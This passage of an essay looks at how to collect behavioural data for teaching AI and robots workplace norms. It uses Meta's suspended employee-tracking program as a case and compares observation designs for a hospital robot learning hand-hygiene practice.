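Zuckerberg conceded that Meta wasn't explaining the program in its usual detail and told employees that more detail wouldn't be in their strategic interest, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*. In late May, however, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the tool was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites. Meta also acknowledged that it would capture emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to US staff. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that people had written those messages to do their jobs, so feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator that EU employees' data didn't fall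 within the tool's primary purpose.

Reuters reported that employees distributed pamphlets and started a petition, both citing the US law that protects workers who organize. By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Meta then made concessions in a June 2 memo, which let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to Paul (2026) in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*.

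Three weeks later, on June 22, Meta announced that it was pausing the program after an employee reported that staff throughout the company could open the collected data, including private conversations and performance information. A Meta spokesperson said in Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) that the company had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly. Staff were notified that 45,000 data tables had been exposed, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

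The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended but not canceled, and reported that participation would be optional if Meta revived it. Meta hasn't said whether the recordings trained any model, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found in late October that accounts conflict on this.

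Nobody has published a comparison of how Meta's employees worked before and after the announcement. Without one, we can't infer from their anger that they clicked differently, or from the program's suspension that the data were bad. The data on dropdown menus may have been fine, because few people can keep up an unnatural way of moving a mouse all day, and they have little reason to try.

There is better reason to doubt what the recordings would show about judgment and norms. When an employee worried about the tool's access to Gmail, Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. An employee who took that advice changed the behavior that Meta was recording. If people also used the pause button whenever they handled something sensitive, a model trained on the recordings would have seen few examples of how careful employees treat sensitive material. The data would have this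 gap even if everyone behaved naturally whenever the tool was on.

The case provides clearer evidence about trust. Meta gave notice but offered neither a choice nor a full explanation. It didn't get the cooperation that advocates of openness expect, and it lost its source of data within about two months. The same security failure would have revealed a secret program.

### Designs in between

The hospital can tell staff that sensors will record hand-cleaning on some shifts over the next six months, and explain why, without saying which shifts. If a nurse works 100 shifts in that time and the hospital records two of them, she has a 2% chance of being recorded on any given shift. If her behavior changes in proportion to that chance, she cleans her hands in passing 10.5% of the time instead of 10%. If the hospital recorded half of her shifts, the rate would be 22.5%. People don't react to small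 chances in exact proportion, but a rare recording should be easier to forget than a constant one. People also seem to react less to sensors than to a person in the room, as in Hagel and colleagues' study.

General notice also meets much of what the law requires, because staff already have the information when the recording starts. The notice has to name the real purpose. In the four-group test, the hospital told staff that it used the sensors for restocking. If it also wants to use the sensor records to study hand-cleaning or correct the robot's training data, it should tell everyone so from the start, in the same words.

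Waiting for staff to get used to the robot is even easier, and it raises no consent problem as long as the hospital has told them what the robot does. But the hospital would need records of how staff behave when unwatched to check that waiting had worked, and with those records it could correct the data without waiting.

Another option is to record covertly, lock the files, ask each person for consent before anyone looks, and delete the files of those who refuse. The refusals may introduce little bias. Suppose half the staff clean their hands before 80% of touches and the other half before 40%, for an average of 60%. If 90% of the careful half consent but only 60% of the others do, the remaining records show a rate of 64%. That is an error of 4 points, compared with 30 for a visible observer. The main objections are that the GDPR requires notice at the time of collection and that the method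 works only once per person, since anyone who has received such a request will expect another.

Asking beforehand avoids both difficulties. Psychologists use a procedure called authorized deception, in which they tell participants that a study will mislead them, but not about what, and participants agree to this in advance. In a 2010 experiment on pain, Martin and Katz found that such a warning didn't change the size of the placebo effect. The ward wouldn't even have to mislead anyone. Volunteers would agree to let sensors record them on a few randomly chosen shifts, knowing that nobody will tell them which.

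For most purposes, the best design uses such volunteers to calibrate a much larger announced set. Their watched and unwatched records let the joint model correct everyone else's. Volunteers will probably be more conscientious than average, but this matters less than it seems, because the hospital compares each volunteer's watched records with her own unwatched ones. The correction goes wrong only if volunteers react to observers differently from their colleagues. In Taiwan, nurses and physicians reacted very differently from each other, so the hospital needs volunteers from every occupation.

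### A table for deciding

The target norm determines which records a project needs, and the other considerations limit how it can get them:

| Consideration | Situation | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Practised norm | Announced observation, corrected with unwatched records from volunteers |
| Target | Professed norm | Announced observation by the people whose approval matters, with an anonymous survey |
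| Target | Norm wanted for the AI | A survey first, then lessons and questions about the details |
| Stakes | A mistake could injure someone | Write the rule down, and use behavior only to learn its exceptions |
| Stakes | Low, in a public place, with nobody identifiable | Covert counting is acceptable |
| Repetition | One short study | General notice with unannounced timing |
| Repetition | The AI keeps learning for years | Full notice, since people will find out anyway |
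| Demonstrators' interests | Nothing to gain or lose | Lessons |
| Demonstrators' interests | They fear discipline or replacement, or want a stricter rule for others | Written protection, unwatched records and one vote per person |

When two rows conflict, the one about injury should take priority. After that, demonstrators' interests should count for more than convenience, because lessons are the easiest data to collect and to steer.

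The cafeteria with the tray rack is a good place for covert observation. A researcher can stand by the door and count returned trays for an hour without recording a face. The diners are in public, the count can't harm them, and they have no stake in what a robot later does with its tray.

The ward differs on almost every row. Both norms require clean hands before touching a patient, and a mistake there could spread an infection, so the hospital should program that rule into the robot rather than have the robot learn it. The rest is situation B. The target is the practised norm, the robot will be there for years, and some nurses may worry about how the hospital will use the robot's conclusions. The hospital should therefore give full notice and agree in writing that nothing the robot records will lead to discipline.

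It should then ask for about 100 volunteers from all occupations. They would wear a coded badge for the whole six months, so that the badge doesn't reveal which shifts are recorded. On two random shifts, with the robot parked and no observer on the ward, the sensors would record one touch and one pass by each volunteer. On another shift, they would record the same volunteers beside a visible observer. The badges and sensors take no pictures, so patients wouldn't appear in the files. Volunteers could withdraw their records until training begins.

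The resulting 100 unwatched passes would be enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from 60% on their own, and to check whether observation shifts the rate equally in both situations. Meanwhile, the robot could learn the ward's smaller rules from its announced records. For doubtful cases such as the glass of water, the hospital should ask nurses for marked lessons and an explanation. Before the robot starts work, staff and patients should see the rules it has learned and be able to object.
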